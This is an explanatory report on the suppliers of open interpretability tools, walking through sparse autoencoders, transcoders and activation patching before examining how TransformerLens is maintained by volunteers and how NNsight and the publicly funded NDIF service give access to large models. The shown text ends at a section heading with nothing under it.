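# Who supplies open interpretability and safety tools: frontier labs and independent groups

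## What interpretability and safety tools consist of, and who can supply them

A large language model is a program whose behaviour comes from millions or billions of numbers, called parameters, which are adjusted by a training process rather than written by engineers. Interpretability is the branch of AI research that tries to explain what those numbers do. Its most ambitious form, mechanistic interpretability, aims to reverse-engineer the model's computation. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues, 2025) divides this work into three steps: breaking a network into parts, proposing what each part does, and testing the proposal. Auditing, a neighbouring field, examines how a model behaves in awkward situations without studying its internals.

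Interpretability and safety research both rely on shared tools, many of them free to download. Frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable models (mainly Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI), supply some of these tools, and independent groups of many kinds supply others. It is hard to say how much each contributes, because a single tool often has several suppliers.

### One prompt in a small model

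TransformerLens' *transformer_lens.ActivationCache*, a documentation page for a research library, uses the example prompt "Why did the chicken cross the", which most English speakers would finish with "road". The model in the example is a toy called tiny-stories-1M.

Language models work on tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary, here of 50,257 entries. The prompt fills seven positions, one for each of its six words and one for a marker at the start of the text. The model first turns each token into a vector of 64 numbers, called its embedding. The vectors then pass through eight layers, each with two halves. The attention half moves information between positions, so the computation at the final "the" can draw on "chicken" and "cross". The MLP half (multilayer perceptron, a plain block of artificial neurons) handles each position separately. Sawant and Krejčí (2026),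 in *Mechanistic Interpretability for Neural Networks*, attribute the more abstract processing to this half, along with much of the difficulty of interpreting a model. After the last layer, the model converts the vector at the final position into a score for each vocabulary entry. The entry with the highest score is the most likely next token.

A layer does not replace the vector it receives. It adds to it. Leaving out some detail, one layer does this to the vector $x$ at a given position:

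$$x_{\text{mid}} = x + \sum_{h} \text{attn}_h, \qquad x_{\text{next}} = x_{\text{mid}} + \text{MLP}(x_{\text{mid}})$$

where each $\text{attn}_h$ is the output of one attention head, a unit that fetches information from this and earlier positions. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, an Anthropic paper, call this running sum the residual stream. Whatever a layer adds stays in the sum unless a later layer cancels it. The stream has hundreds of dimensions in most small models and can have tens of thousands in large ones.

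Activations are the vectors that a model computes along the way. For the chicken prompt the residual stream alone comes to 7 × 64 = 448 numbers at each boundary between layers. Since the vector has the same length at every boundary, a researcher can apply the final scoring step early and see how far the prediction has got, a trick that goes by the name of the logit lens. In the toy model it gives this:

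| Layers completed | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tokens scoring above "road" | 4,442 | 382 | 982 | 1,160 | 408 | 145 | 78 | 387 | 6 |

The number of tokens that outrank "road" does not fall steadily from layer to layer, and six still outrank it at the end. The last layer cuts the number from 387 to 6, but the table doesn't show which part of that layer is responsible. To find out, a researcher has to intervene in the computation.

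TransformerLens' *The Hook System* describes a hook point as a named position in the model that passes its input through unchanged until the researcher attaches a function to it. The function can record the activation, alter it, or replace it with another of the same shape. If a model ranks "road" highly as the next word in a prompt about a chicken, a researcher could set the output of one attention head in the last layer to zero and see whether "road" falls in the ranking. The researcher could also run a second prompt, such as one about a sailor, and copy an activation from that run into the chicken run, which is called activation patching. Both methods give causal evidence about what a component does, which observing activations alone cannot provide.

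### Sparse autoencoders and transcoders

Hooks return numbers without labels. Early attempts to find meaning in single neurons were discouraging. In *Towards Monosemanticity*, Bricken, Templeton and colleagues (2023) describe a neuron in a small model that responded to academic citations, English dialogue, web requests and Korean text. Their favoured explanation is superposition, in which a network represents more concepts than it has neurons by giving each concept its own combination of neurons. This works because only a few concepts are present at any one time.

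A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is an attempt to undo that packing. It is a small second network that rewrites an activation as a sum of a few directions from a large learned dictionary. In the notation of He, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Discovering Millions of Interpretable Features with Sparse Autoencoders*, an encoder turns the activation $x$ into a longer list $f(x)$, and a decoder turns that list back into an approximation $\hat{x}$:

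$$f(x) = \text{ReLU}(W_{\text{enc}}\,x + b_{\text{enc}}), \qquad \hat{x} = W_{\text{dec}}\,f(x) + b_{\text{dec}}$$

ReLU sets negative numbers to zero and leaves the rest alone. Each entry of $f(x)$ is a latent, and the matching column of $W_{\text{dec}}$ is that latent's direction. Training adjusts the matrices $W$ and the offsets $b$ to make this loss small:

$$L(x) = \lVert x - \hat{x} \rVert_2^2 + \lambda \lVert f(x) \rVert_1$$

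The first term is the squared reconstruction error. The second adds up the sizes of the latents, so it penalizes every latent in use, and $\lambda$ sets the strength of the penalty.

Suppose the activation has two entries, $x = (3, 4)$, and the dictionary holds three directions, $(1, 0)$, $(0, 1)$ and $(0.6, 0.8)$. The encoder has the same three vectors as its rows, with offsets −4, −4 and −0.5, and the decoder's offset is zero. The encoder computes 3 − 4 = −1, 4 − 4 = 0 and 5 − 0.5 = 4.5. ReLU then gives $f(x) = (0, 0, 4.5)$, so one latent is active. The decoder returns 4.5 × (0.6, 0.8) = (2.7, 3.6). The entries are off by 0.3 and 0.4, so the squared error is 0.25. At $\lambda = 0.2$, the penalty is 0.9 and the loss is 1.15.

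The first two latents could have rebuilt the activation perfectly, as $f(x) = (3, 4, 0)$, but the penalty would then be 0.2 × 7 = 1.4. The loss is lower for the slightly wrong answer that uses one latent than for the exact answer that uses two. Moving the third offset from −0.5 to −0.1 would lower the loss further, to 0.99, and training repeats such corrections many times. Bricken and colleagues trained on 8 billion activations from a layer of 512 neurons, with dictionaries of up to 131,072 latents. In many newer SAEs, including those of He and colleagues, the penalty counts the active latents instead of adding up their sizes.

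Training produces latents without labels, so someone has to look up the texts on which each latent is most active and work out what those texts have in common.

A transcoder has the same encoder and decoder but a different target. The SAE tries to give back the activation it received; the transcoder receives the input of an MLP layer and tries to produce that layer's output. The only change in the loss is that $\text{MLP}(x)$ takes the place of $x$:

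$$L_{\text{TC}}(x) = \lVert \text{MLP}(x) - \text{TC}(x) \rVert_2^2 + \lambda \lVert f(x) \rVert_1$$

Suppose the MLP layer turns the toy activation (3, 4) into (1, −2). As a prediction of that result, the SAE's output of (2.7, 3.6) has a squared error of 34.25. A transcoder could keep the same encoder but learn the direction (0.2, −0.4) for the third latent. It would then output (0.9, −1.8), with a squared error of 0.05.

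Transcoders imitate an MLP layer so that researchers can trace steps through it. In *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits*, Dunefsky, Chlenski and Nanda show that an earlier transcoder latent's direct contribution to a later one is its activation on the prompt multiplied by a fixed number that depends only on the two latents' vectors. With SAEs on either side of an MLP layer, no such fixed number exists, because the effect of one latent on the other passes through all the neurons in between and changes with the input. Transcoder latents do not seem to be harder to interpret than SAE latents. In a blind comparison of 50 random latents of each type, the three researchers could interpret 41 from the transcoder and 38 from the SAE, a gap too small to mean much. Anthropic later built on this way of tracing steps with cross-layer transcoders, whose latents can write to many layers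 at once, and researchers use them to draw attribution graphs.

### The layers of supply

Somebody has to provide each part of all this, and the parts come apart more easily than one might expect.

| Layer | What it gives a researcher | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Open-weight model | Parameters that anyone can download, so that there is an inside to study | Gemma, Llama, Qwen |
| Access library | Hooks into the model | TransformerLens, NNsight |
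| Trained artefacts | SAEs, transcoders and similar components that took computing to train | Gemma Scope |
| Analysis code | The steps of a particular method, such as drawing an attribution graph | circuit-tracer |
| Viewer and hosting | Web pages for browsing latents, and a place to keep the files | Neuronpedia |
| Computing | Processors to run models too large for one's own machines | National Deep Inference Fabric |
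| Test harness | Software that puts a model through tasks or staged conversations and scores the answers | Inspect, Petri |

Unlike everything else in the table, which depends on the top row, the test harness needs only a model's answers. Auditors can therefore use it on closed models such as Claude or GPT, where outsiders cannot attach a hook.

Access libraries need continual upkeep because new model architectures keep arriving. Early researchers wrote their own hooks for each model. According to *nnterp* (2025), a paper about a common interface for such tools, each architecture in the public repository from which most people load models has its own names and internal structure. A library that offers uniform access has to handle those differences. TransformerLens now covers more than 9,000 open models from over 50 architecture families.

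Trained artefacts have a large upfront cost. He et al., at the Chinese technology company Alibaba and the Beijing Institute of Technology, used 14 data-centre GPUs to train SAEs for three fairly small models in Alibaba's Qwen3 family. The smallest model has 28 layers with three sites in each, so there are 84 places to train an SAE before anyone varies its size or sparsity. For the largest, which has 8 billion parameters, they covered one site in each of the first nine layers. They describe such training as expensive and the supply of open SAEs as limited. The earlier open suites they list are Llama Scope, Qwen-Scope, and Gemma Scope and its successor.

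The field may come to need fewer of these. Any open-weight model already includes its neurons, and in 2026 several researchers argued that the field gave up on them too early. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) found that MLP neurons describe a model's computation as sparsely as SAE latents do. Cammarata's *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, an October essay from the startup Goodfire, went further, estimating that roughly 90% of neurons in one open model have one main job when their positive and negative activations are counted separately. *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) examined what neurons add to the output and found two unrelated concepts at once in at most about 1% of sampled cases.

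Within weeks, inneratom-ai (2026) replied with *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, which measured how many neurons 23 open models must keep active on each token to leave their predictions almost unchanged. In Google's Gemma 3 family, the share falls from 37.9% in the smallest model to 21.5% in the largest, but the number of neurons rises about twentyfold. Even if individual neurons are readable, there may be far too many to read. Shone and Dunlap themselves observe that few tools currently work on neurons, and that most rely on SAEs and transcoders, on directions in the residual stream, or on separate models that describe activations in words.

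### Suppliers, and what to ask about them

There are six kinds of supplier: frontier developers, universities, nonprofits, volunteer projects (whose contributors mostly do the work unpaid or alongside another job), public bodies such as government institutes, and startups. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* has authors from most of these groups. Five of its 29 authors list Anthropic or Google DeepMind as their affiliation, and the rest come from places such as MIT, Northeastern University, Goodfire and the nonprofit EleutherAI. These affiliations give some indication of who does the research but are a poor guide to who pays for the tools.

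It can be difficult to say who supplied a tool. Calling one small release from October 2026 "an Anthropic tool" would be accurate about the method but misleading about nearly everything else. In *Circuits Updates*, Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026) presented an improved version of a lens, a tool that reads out the concepts a model represents at its middle layers. Anthropic's interpretability team developed the original method. The new version came from a project in the company's fellowship programme and incorporates an improvement that others had published on the forum LessWrong. The code is on GitHub and the trained lenses are on Hugging Face, both commercial hosting sites. The demonstration runs on Neuronpedia and uses one of Alibaba's models.

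It helps to ask the same four questions in every case: who devised the method, who wrote the code, who paid for the computing, and who maintains the result now. The last is the easiest to overlook, because much published research code is a reference implementation, which shows how a method works but comes with no promise of maintenance. Priorities also change. Lindsey (2026) wrote in *Interpretability team priorities update* on 3 December 2026 that Anthropic's team had shifted over the past year from its long-term programme of decomposing networks towards work likely to help safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months. People outside the company who rely on tools from the older programme then need to know whether anyone else will maintain them.

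The answers matter because the tools are free. A company that has never fixed a bug in TransformerLens can download it as easily as its contributors can, and it loses nothing by waiting for them to fix the next bug. Every user, even the richest, therefore has some reason to leave the work and expense to others.

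## TransformerLens: an access library kept up by volunteers

TransformerLens, the library used in the chicken example, has had this problem from the start. Sawant and Krejčí call it a key practical tool for reverse-engineering models, and companies and research groups build on it. But a few individuals maintain it, and the lead maintainer has changed three times.

### Four maintainers

Neel Nanda created TransformerLens in 2022, at first under the name EasyTransformer, shortly after leaving Anthropic's interpretability team to try independent research. In the README, the front page of the library's code, Nanda recalls becoming "extremely frustrated by the state of open source tooling". Good free software existed for training and running models, but there was very little for looking inside them. Anthropic's researchers had Garcon, an internal tool built by Nelson Elhage and Chris Olah, and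 Nanda took most of the inspiration for the library's core features from Garcon's interface. Nanda wanted the library to serve people outside frontier labs, who might have only a small model and an online notebook.

By early 2024, many pull requests (changes proposed by outside contributors) had gone unanswered for a long time. At the end of March, Joseph Bloom, who maintained the library after Nanda and is named as co-author in the project's citation, asked Bryce Meyer, a software engineer, to take over. In *TransformerLens 2.0*, Meyer reports that he started part time in April and dealt with every open pull request within the first month. He merged about 30 of them, from around 20 people. Meyer said he was not a researcher, and he hoped to do the job full time for at least a year.

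In 2025 Meyer sought money for this work on Manifund, a crowdfunding site for charitable projects. On the project's page, *transformerlens bridge funding*, he requested $10,000 for two months of his own time and $3,000 for Fabian, a mentee who had contributed for a year. A total of $30,000 would let him manage the library for the rest of 2025. Nanda, who had suggested the application, funded the two months and declared a conflict of interest because some of his own projects would benefit. One supporter pointed out that more than 500 public code repositories relied on the package, including some from Meta and several AI safety organizations. Meyer later wrote that he had funding for full-time development until the end of the year, but he did not name the source.

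At $5,000 a month, a year of Meyer's time would cost only $60,000. Yet the page shows no contribution from any frontier developer as a company, and neither the README nor the version 3.0 announcement lists a funder for 2026.

Meyer then had to step back before version 3.0 was finished. Jonah Larson, also a software engineer, knew Meyer from a previous job. He began contributing in autumn 2025 and became primary maintainer in February 2026 (Larson, 2026, *TransformerLens 3.0*). The release followed in April, and Larson credits Meyer with most of its design and a good deal of help in finishing it. The handover went well, but like the one to Meyer, it depended on personal connections. If Meyer had not already introduced Larson to the project, it is unclear who would have finished the release.

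### Hooks, caches and edits

A researcher names a model, and the library loads it from Hugging Face, whose Transformers software contains the standard code for most open-weight models. The library then registers hook points throughout the model, each with an address. For example, `blocks.0.hook_in` is the residual stream as it enters the first layer, and `blocks.0.attn.hook_pattern` shows how much each attention head in that layer draws on each earlier position.

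Most work in TransformerLens uses two commands. `run_with_cache` runs the model on a prompt and returns the scores for the next token and a cache of activations stored by address. `run_with_hooks` runs the model with the researcher's own functions attached at chosen addresses.

These are enough for activation patching. An example prompt is "When John and Mary went to the shops, John gave the milk to", which should continue with "Mary". TransformerLens' documentation includes a demonstration on sentences like this, which come from *Interpretability in the Wild*, a paper by the nonprofit Redwood Research. In GPT-2 small, an early OpenAI model with 12 layers, the prompt fills 15 positions, including the start marker, and the second "John" is at position 11.

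The experiment needs three runs:

1. **Clean run.** The researcher runs the prompt as it stands and caches the activations.
2. **Corrupted run.** The researcher changes the second "John" to "Mary", so that the right answer becomes "John". The two prompts have the same length and differ at one position.
3. **Patched run.** The researcher runs the corrupted prompt again, but with a hook that replaces one activation with its value from the clean run.

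To compare the runs, the researcher subtracts the score of "John" from the score of "Mary", which gives the logit difference. Call it $\Delta$, and number its values by run: $\Delta_1$ for the clean run, $\Delta_2$ for the corrupted one and $\Delta_3$ for the patched one. *From Early Encoding to Late Suppression* (2026), a study of how models count letters, measures the effect of a patch as the share of the clean performance that it restores:

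$$\text{share restored} = \frac{\Delta_3 - \Delta_2}{\Delta_1 - \Delta_2}$$

In an invented example, $\Delta$ is 3 in the clean run and −3 in the corrupted one. The researcher patches the residual stream at the last position as it enters the seventh layer, and $\Delta$ rises to 1.5. The share restored is (1.5 + 3) / (3 + 3) = 0.75, so most of the information about which name to give has already reached the last position by that depth.

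Some patching results can be predicted from how the model works. Patching position 11 before the first layer must give exactly 1, because the prompts differ only there and the patch turns one into the other. Patching any earlier position must give 0, because a token can't affect the positions before it, so those activations are the same in both runs. After the last layer, patching the final position gives 1 again. The researcher doesn't know the route the information takes in between. Covering five positions in 12 layers takes 60 patched runs, and the resulting map shows where the information leaves the second "John" and where it arrives. The next step is usually to patch single attention heads. Using more rigorous methods, Redwood's researchers identified a circuit of 26 heads in seven categories for this task.

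*Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models* (2023) recommends the logit difference as the measure, partly because it can expose components that work against the right answer. For example, if patching one head moved $\Delta$ from −3 to −3.6, the share restored would be −0.1. This share is calculated by dividing by the gap between the clean and corrupted runs, so a small gap would inflate every result. The letter-counting study, *From Early Encoding to Late Suppression*, therefore kept only pairs of prompts with a gap of more than 0.5.

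### Rewriting every model

Work with TransformerLens assumes that the model with hooks computes the same thing as the original. Ensuring this took a lot of work in versions 1 and 2, because the library did not run the original code but fitted every supported model into its own single transformer implementation, HookedTransformer. TransformerLens' *Getting Started* explains that this design let researchers reuse analysis code on another model by changing only the model's name.

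The drawback was that somebody had to re-create each new architecture inside the library and write code to convert its weights. TransformerLens' documentation for the old design lists 21 conversion modules, three of them for successive generations of Qwen. Support lagged behind the field, and requests for particular models accumulated. Missing models were among the most common complaints Meyer heard from users in 2024. Many people did not know how to add a model, and those who tried had trouble matching the scores of Hugging Face's version.

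Any mismatch between the library's copy of a model and the original could become a bug. According to the notes for version 2.9.0, reproduced in Safety's *Transformer-lens*, a number of models now behave "closer to how they behave in Transformers", so they had evidently behaved somewhat differently before. One fix was for the Bloom family, which produced strange outputs when the library reused stored results from earlier tokens. Small discrepancies may be harmless, but a researcher who runs patching experiments on a faulty copy is partly studying its errors.

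### Wrapping the original instead

In 2024 Meyer suggested three solutions, though he thought it very likely that none of them was the right one. The project went on to build roughly one of the three, a general wrapper around Hugging Face's models. The 2025 funding request described a working proof of concept and forecast a beta version within two months. The finished version was released on 17 April 2026.

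TransformerBridge, the main feature of version 3.0, runs Hugging Face's existing implementation of a model, so contributors no longer have to rewrite the computation. For each architecture, a contributor writes an adapter that records where the embedding, attention, MLP and normalization parts are. The library then attaches the same hook points, under the same addresses, to every architecture. One adapter works for all models with that architecture. Larson reports that version 3.0 supported 48 architectures and 9,000 models at release. Version 2.0 covered about two dozen model families, and Meyer reported a total of about 200 models for version 2.

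The bridge also changes some of the numbers that researchers see. Models normalize the residual stream before most computations, and part of this step multiplies each entry by a learned number. The old loader merged those numbers into the next weight matrix. If $g$ is the list of learned numbers, $\hat{x}$ the normalized vector and $W$ the next matrix, then

$$W(g \odot \hat{x}) = (W\,\text{diag}(g))\,\hat{x}$$

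where $\odot$ multiplies entry by entry. Both sides give the same result, but the weights and some activations along the way differ. Version 3.0 keeps the original weights unless the researcher switches on a compatibility mode. TransformerLens' migration guide calls this the biggest change in behaviour, and anyone comparing new activations with those from an older paper needs to know about it.

Running Hugging Face's code also has drawbacks. That code controls the loop over the layers, so a researcher cannot start a run halfway through the model, according to TransformerLens' *transformer_lens.model_bridge.bridge module*. Starting halfway would have avoided recomputing the layers below the patch in the patching experiment. Changes to Hugging Face's code can also break TransformerLens. When version 5 of Hugging Face's Transformers software came out, contributors had to adapt both the old and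 the new parts of the library. NNsight, another access library, runs Hugging Face's code too, and *nnterp*, which builds on NNsight, includes automatic checks that caught a bug in one Transformers release on the first day.

### What the release left undone

Larson's announcement listed some unfinished work, including two items that mattered especially for large models. The bridge had no option for splitting a model across several GPUs, though the old loader did, and Larson had yet to document and test quantized loading, which stores each parameter in fewer bits. At two bytes per parameter, a model with 70 billion parameters takes up 140 gigabytes, too much for most single GPUs. At four bits per parameter, it needs 35 gigabytes.

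By the end of May, about six weeks later, TransformerLens' *transformer_lens.model_bridge.sources.transformers module* listed several ways to spread a model over GPUs. For quantized models, the researcher loads the model with Hugging Face's software and passes it to the bridge. A later change added a test system for multiple GPUs and fixed several bugs, according to the commit log (a record of every change to the code) in a mirror called TransformerLens' *A library for mechanistic interpretability of GPT-style language models*.

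New architectures kept coming. Larson had announced a plan to have Claude, Anthropic's model, draft adapters, and by the summer it was doing so on a large scale. One batch of changes added dozens of adapters, with Claude Fable 5 listed in the log as co-author throughout. The library, which began as a public substitute for Anthropic's internal tool, now contains a good deal of code written by Claude.

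Code that takes less work to write still has to be checked. In July 2026 the project's registry listed 15,585 supported models. Of these, 1,109 (about 7%) had passed the tests that compare the bridge with the original. For the rest, "supported" means an adapter exists for the architecture. The batch's tests ran on ordinary processors, which limited them to models of up to roughly 10 billion parameters. For several families that exist only in larger sizes, the project could test only a tiny stand-in model.

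Testing an adapter on a small stand-in model can miss errors. The adapter for one architecture, AFMoE, passed on a tiny model with random weights, but on a real model with 6 billion parameters, compatibility mode gave a loss of 10.87, compared with 2.34 for the original. A loss of 2.34 is equivalent to choosing among about 10 equally likely tokens, and a loss of 10.87 to choosing among more than 50,000. The error came from merging the normalization weights into the next matrix, which is harmless in most models but changed what this one computed.

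Another bug affected more than one architecture. Many models are trained with dropout, which switches off random activations and should stop when training ends. The bridge's wrappers had stayed in training mode, so the same prompt could give different activations each time in any model with a nonzero dropout setting. The bug surfaced only because a small test model for a new adapter happened to have dropout turned on. Neuronpedia (2026) reports that comparing its own interp-engine with rival tools has exposed bugs in those tools.

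Someone also has to review contributors' changes. One contributor, working with an earlier Claude model, wrote a change that lets the library open partly trained lens files from another project. Larson's comments led to three more rounds of corrections, on details such as which field in the file holds the number of prompts. Many architectures also still lack an adapter. The July registry update removed 49 from the list of those without one and added 19, leaving 484.

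## NNsight and the National Deep Inference Fabric: publicly funded access to large models

TransformerLens runs on the researcher's own hardware, so its users can only study models that fit there. For most universities this rules out the largest open-weight models. NNsight, an access library from Northeastern University in Boston, offers a way around the problem. A researcher can write an experiment on a laptop and run it on the National Deep Inference Fabric (NDIF), a free service that hosts large models and that the US government funds. (Inference is the field's word for running a trained model.)

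### Why the largest models are out of reach

Meta released Llama 3.1 405B in July 2024. It has 405 billion parameters, and at 16 bits each, which is two bytes, they take up

$$405 \times 10^9 \times 2\ \text{bytes} = 810\ \text{GB}$$

The H100, a common data-centre GPU, has 80 GB of memory. The model's weights alone would require eleven of them, and a server usually holds eight. The researcher therefore needs two servers, plus code that works when each GPU holds only part of the model. In *Creating a Resilient AI Ecosystem with NDIF and NNsight* (2024), David Bau, the Northeastern computer scientist who directs NDIF, put the practical limit for most academics at about 100 billion parameters.

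Somebody else could hold the model and send the activations over a network, but there are a lot of them. Llama 3.1 405B has 126 layers and a residual stream of 16,384 dimensions. For a text of 1,000 tokens, the outputs of all the layers come to

$$126 \times 16{,}384 \times 1{,}000 \times 2\ \text{bytes} \approx 4.1\ \text{GB}$$

At 60 megabytes per second, this takes 69 seconds to download. A study with a thousand such texts would need 19 hours, and any edit to the activations would have to be sent back. Most of this traffic would be wasted. In the patching experiment with John and Mary, for example, the researcher only wanted the logit difference, which is one number per run.

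Interpretability researchers have mostly studied much smaller models. In *NNsight and NDIF*, Fiotto-Kaufman, Loftus and colleagues (2024) started with the 411 works cited in a review of the field and recorded the largest model used in each of the 184 that ran experiments on open-weight transformers. Of the papers published since February 2023, 60.6% used only models that score below 40% on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam on which guessing gives 25%. In 2019–2020 the median open-weight model released was 2.7 times as large as the median model studied, and by 2024 it was 10.3 times as large.

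Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues suggest that hardware and engineering barriers explain part of the gap. That seems right, but their survey can't show how large a part. Small models are also quicker to experiment on, and GPT-2 is good enough for many questions about methods.

### Sending the experiment to the model

NNsight sends the experiment to the model instead of bringing the activations to the researcher. One of the paper's examples uses two prompts, "The Louvre is located in the city of" and "The Colosseum is located in the city of". The researcher copies one activation, at the last token of the monument's name, from the Colosseum prompt into the Louvre prompt at the sixth layer. The model then answers "Rome" instead of "Paris". With a remote model, the published design works like this:

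1. NNsight downloads an outline of the model, which has the names and shapes of its parts but no weights. A laptop can easily hold it.
2. The researcher writes the edit as ordinary Python inside a marked block. Nothing runs yet. NNsight records each operation as a node in an intervention graph, here "read this activation", "write it there" and "save the output".
3. At the end of the block, NNsight converts the graph to text and sends it to NDIF. The setting `remote=True` is all that distinguishes this from a local run.
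4. NDIF puts the request in a queue for the right model. When its turn comes, the server runs the model and carries out the researcher's operations at the layers that the graph names. The later layers then work with the edited values.
5. The server returns the values that the researcher marked for saving. It discards everything else as soon as no remaining operation needs it.

The researcher can also include the final calculation in the graph, so the server computes the logit difference and sends back a few bytes.

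In the paper's notation, the model's own computation is a graph $C$ with variable nodes $V$, which are values, and apply nodes $A$, which are operations. The researcher's edit is a smaller graph $C'$ with nodes $V'$ and $A'$. Two sets of edges join them:

$$\mathcal{G} \subseteq V \times A', \qquad \mathcal{S} \subseteq V' \times A$$

The getters $\mathcal{G}$ carry activations from the model into the edit, and the setters $\mathcal{S}$ carry the results back. The combined graph must not contain a loop. Within a single run, a researcher can use the sixth layer's output to change the tenth layer, but not the reverse, because the sixth layer finishes before the tenth runs.

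Recording experiments as graphs also makes it safer to share a model. Garcon, the internal Anthropic tool that inspired TransformerLens, gave researchers remote access to large models. But according to Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues, it let users run arbitrary code, so each needed a separate copy of the model. Separate copies of an 810 GB model quickly get expensive. NDIF's users share one copy, and their edits apply only to their own run and leave the stored weights unchanged.

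When a model is spread over several GPUs, the server gathers the slices of an activation, applies a researcher's edit to the whole activation, and splits the result up again, so researchers don't have to rewrite their code for the larger machine. They can also bundle many runs into one request. The paper includes code that trains a small add-on to a 70-billion-parameter model entirely on the server and returns only the trained add-on.

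NNsight is still under active development. The latest version on PyPI, the main index of Python software, is 0.8.4, released on 23 November 2026. Researchers still describe what should happen inside the model, and the same code runs locally or on NDIF.

### Speed, and what it depends on

In a paper presented at the machine-learning conference ICLR in 2025, Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues began by comparing how fast NNsight and three other access libraries ran activation patching on 32 John-and-Mary sentences, using a machine with four H100s. On Llama 3.1 8B, all four libraries took between 0.33 and 0.35 seconds. On GPT-2 XL, TransformerLens took 0.21 seconds and the others took 0.07. TransformerLens also took 21 seconds to load Llama, while the others took 4.5 to 6, probably because it converted the weights to its own format. These figures predate TransformerLens 3.0, which keeps the original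 weights by default. Speed is therefore not much of a reason for people with their own GPUs to choose NNsight.

The second test compared local and remote runs on OPT, a family of models from Meta that come in many sizes. The times are in seconds:

| Parameters | Loading, local | Loading, remote | Patching, local | Patching, remote |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 125 million | 0.64 | 0.15 | 0.02 | 0.54 |
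| 2.7 billion | 1.87 | 0.36 | 0.12 | 0.49 |
| 13 billion | 5.97 | 0.37 | 0.43 | 0.77 |
| 66 billion | 23.70 | 0.42 | 1.89 | 2.74 |

The patching itself was slower on NDIF at every size, because each request has to travel there and back. The whole advantage came from loading, since NDIF already had the model in memory. But a local user only loads the model once. For the largest model, the local machine catches up after $n$ patching runs, where

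$$23.70 + 1.89n = 0.42 + 2.74n \quad\Rightarrow\quad n \approx 27$$

A map of 60 patched runs, like the one in the John-and-Mary example, would take about 137 seconds locally and 165 remotely. Bundling the runs into one request should narrow the difference. NDIF's main benefit is access to hardware rather than speed, since researchers without a suitable machine cannot do the runs locally at all.

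A third test compared NDIF with Petals, an earlier project that splits a model among volunteers' computers. Petals leaves any edits to the user's own machine, so activations must be sent to the user and back during the run, whereas NDIF keeps them on the server. On identical hardware with a 60-megabyte-per-second connection, the two were about equally fast at plain text prediction, but NDIF was much faster at patching.

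The last test simulated between 1 and 100 people using Llama 3.1 8B at once on a single GPU. Each sent a prompt of up to 24 tokens and asked for the output of one random layer. The median response time grew roughly in proportion to the number of users and became less predictable, as expected when users share a model but the server handles their requests one after another. If a hundred people each sent a patching job that took 1.9 seconds to compute, as on the 66-billion-parameter model, the last of them would wait about three minutes. Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues planned to shorten the wait by combining several users' requests in a single run.

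### Nine million dollars and 32 GPUs

NDIF's money comes mainly from the US National Science Foundation (NSF). In May 2024, NSF announced a $9 million grant to Northeastern for the project, running from 1 May 2024 to 30 April 2028. NSF pays out such grants in stages. HigherGov's *National Deep Inference Fabric for Very Large Language Models*, a copy of the federal award record, shows that the commitment grew from an initial $1.6 million to $6.2 million by August 2025, with about $2.8 million of the announced sum still to come. In 2026, NSF's *NAIRR at 2 years* still presented NDIF as one of the projects in the National AI Research Resource, a government programme that gives researchers access to computing.

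The $9 million comes to $2.25 million a year over four years. That is nearly 40 times the $60,000 that a year of Bryce Meyer's work on TransformerLens would have cost, although Northeastern also has to run a service and a national training programme. NDIF lists three software engineers and an outreach manager, led by Bau and four other professors. One of the engineers, Jaden Fiotto-Kaufman, is the paper's first author. If a staff member leaves, the university can advertise the job, whereas TransformerLens has had to rely on its maintainers' personal contacts.

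The National Center for Supercomputing Applications (NCSA) at the University of Illinois Urbana-Champaign provides the computing. The original plan was to use DeltaAI, a new cluster there. According to NDIF's *The Fabric*, the service now runs on Delta, an older cluster that NSF also paid for.

Northeastern's researchers devised the method, wrote the code and still maintain it, and the public pays for the computing. In their acknowledgements, Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues thank NSF and some charitable funders, including Open Philanthropy, but name no AI company as a funder. Companies contribute the models, most of which come from Meta and the Chinese company DeepSeek rather than from the three main frontier developers.

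The hardware is modest by the standards of AI companies. In mid-2026, NDIF's *Cracking open AI's black box* listed one server with eight H200 GPUs and six servers with four smaller A40s each, or 32 GPUs in all. The H200s in Delta have 141 GB of memory each, according to NCSA's *Delta*, so the large server has 1,128 GB. Llama 3.1 405B fits, with 318 GB left for activations and researchers' edits. DeepSeek R1, the other very large model on offer, has 671 billion parameters and needs at least 671 GB even at one byte per parameter, so the server can't hold both models at once.

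This may be why NDIF labelled only Llama 3.1 8B and 70B "hot" and the two largest models "warm". Presumably the hot models stay in memory and the warm ones load on request. If so, users of the largest models lose some of the advantage that the tests measured. On the paper's local machine, a 70-billion-parameter model took 44 seconds to load. At the same rate, the 405-billion-parameter model would take about four minutes.

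NDIF counts more than 110 published papers that used its tools, and its online chat community has over 1,200 members. The paper count covers both NNsight and the hosted service in Illinois. Some researchers may have run NNsight only on their own GPUs, so the count doesn't show how much the publicly funded computing contributed.

### nnterp and Workbench

NNsight keeps each model's own names for its parts. In the examples on PyPI, GPT-2's layers are under `model.transformer.h` and Llama's are under `model.model.layers`, so moving an experiment from one to the other means changing the code. *nnterp* provides one set of names for both, and NDIF advertises that it also includes ready-made versions of common methods, such as the logit lens. Clément Dumas, who wrote *nnterp*, was at the École Normale Supérieure Paris-Saclay and MATS, a training programme for AI safety researchers, when its paper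 came out. He was an early outside user of NNsight, and Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues thanked him for feedback. The code for *nnterp* is now in NDIF's own collection.

Workbench is a web page where people who don't want to program can apply interpretability methods to the models that NDIF hosts. NDIF (2025) opened it as a public beta in October 2025, promising that anyone could look inside a 405-billion-parameter model without writing code. *NDIF*, a poster for neuroscientists by Northeastern's researchers, presents NNsight, nnterp and Workbench as the project's three core tools. Other groups' tools also build on NNsight, including circuit-tracer, a library for drawing attribution graphs.

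### After the grant, and behind closed models

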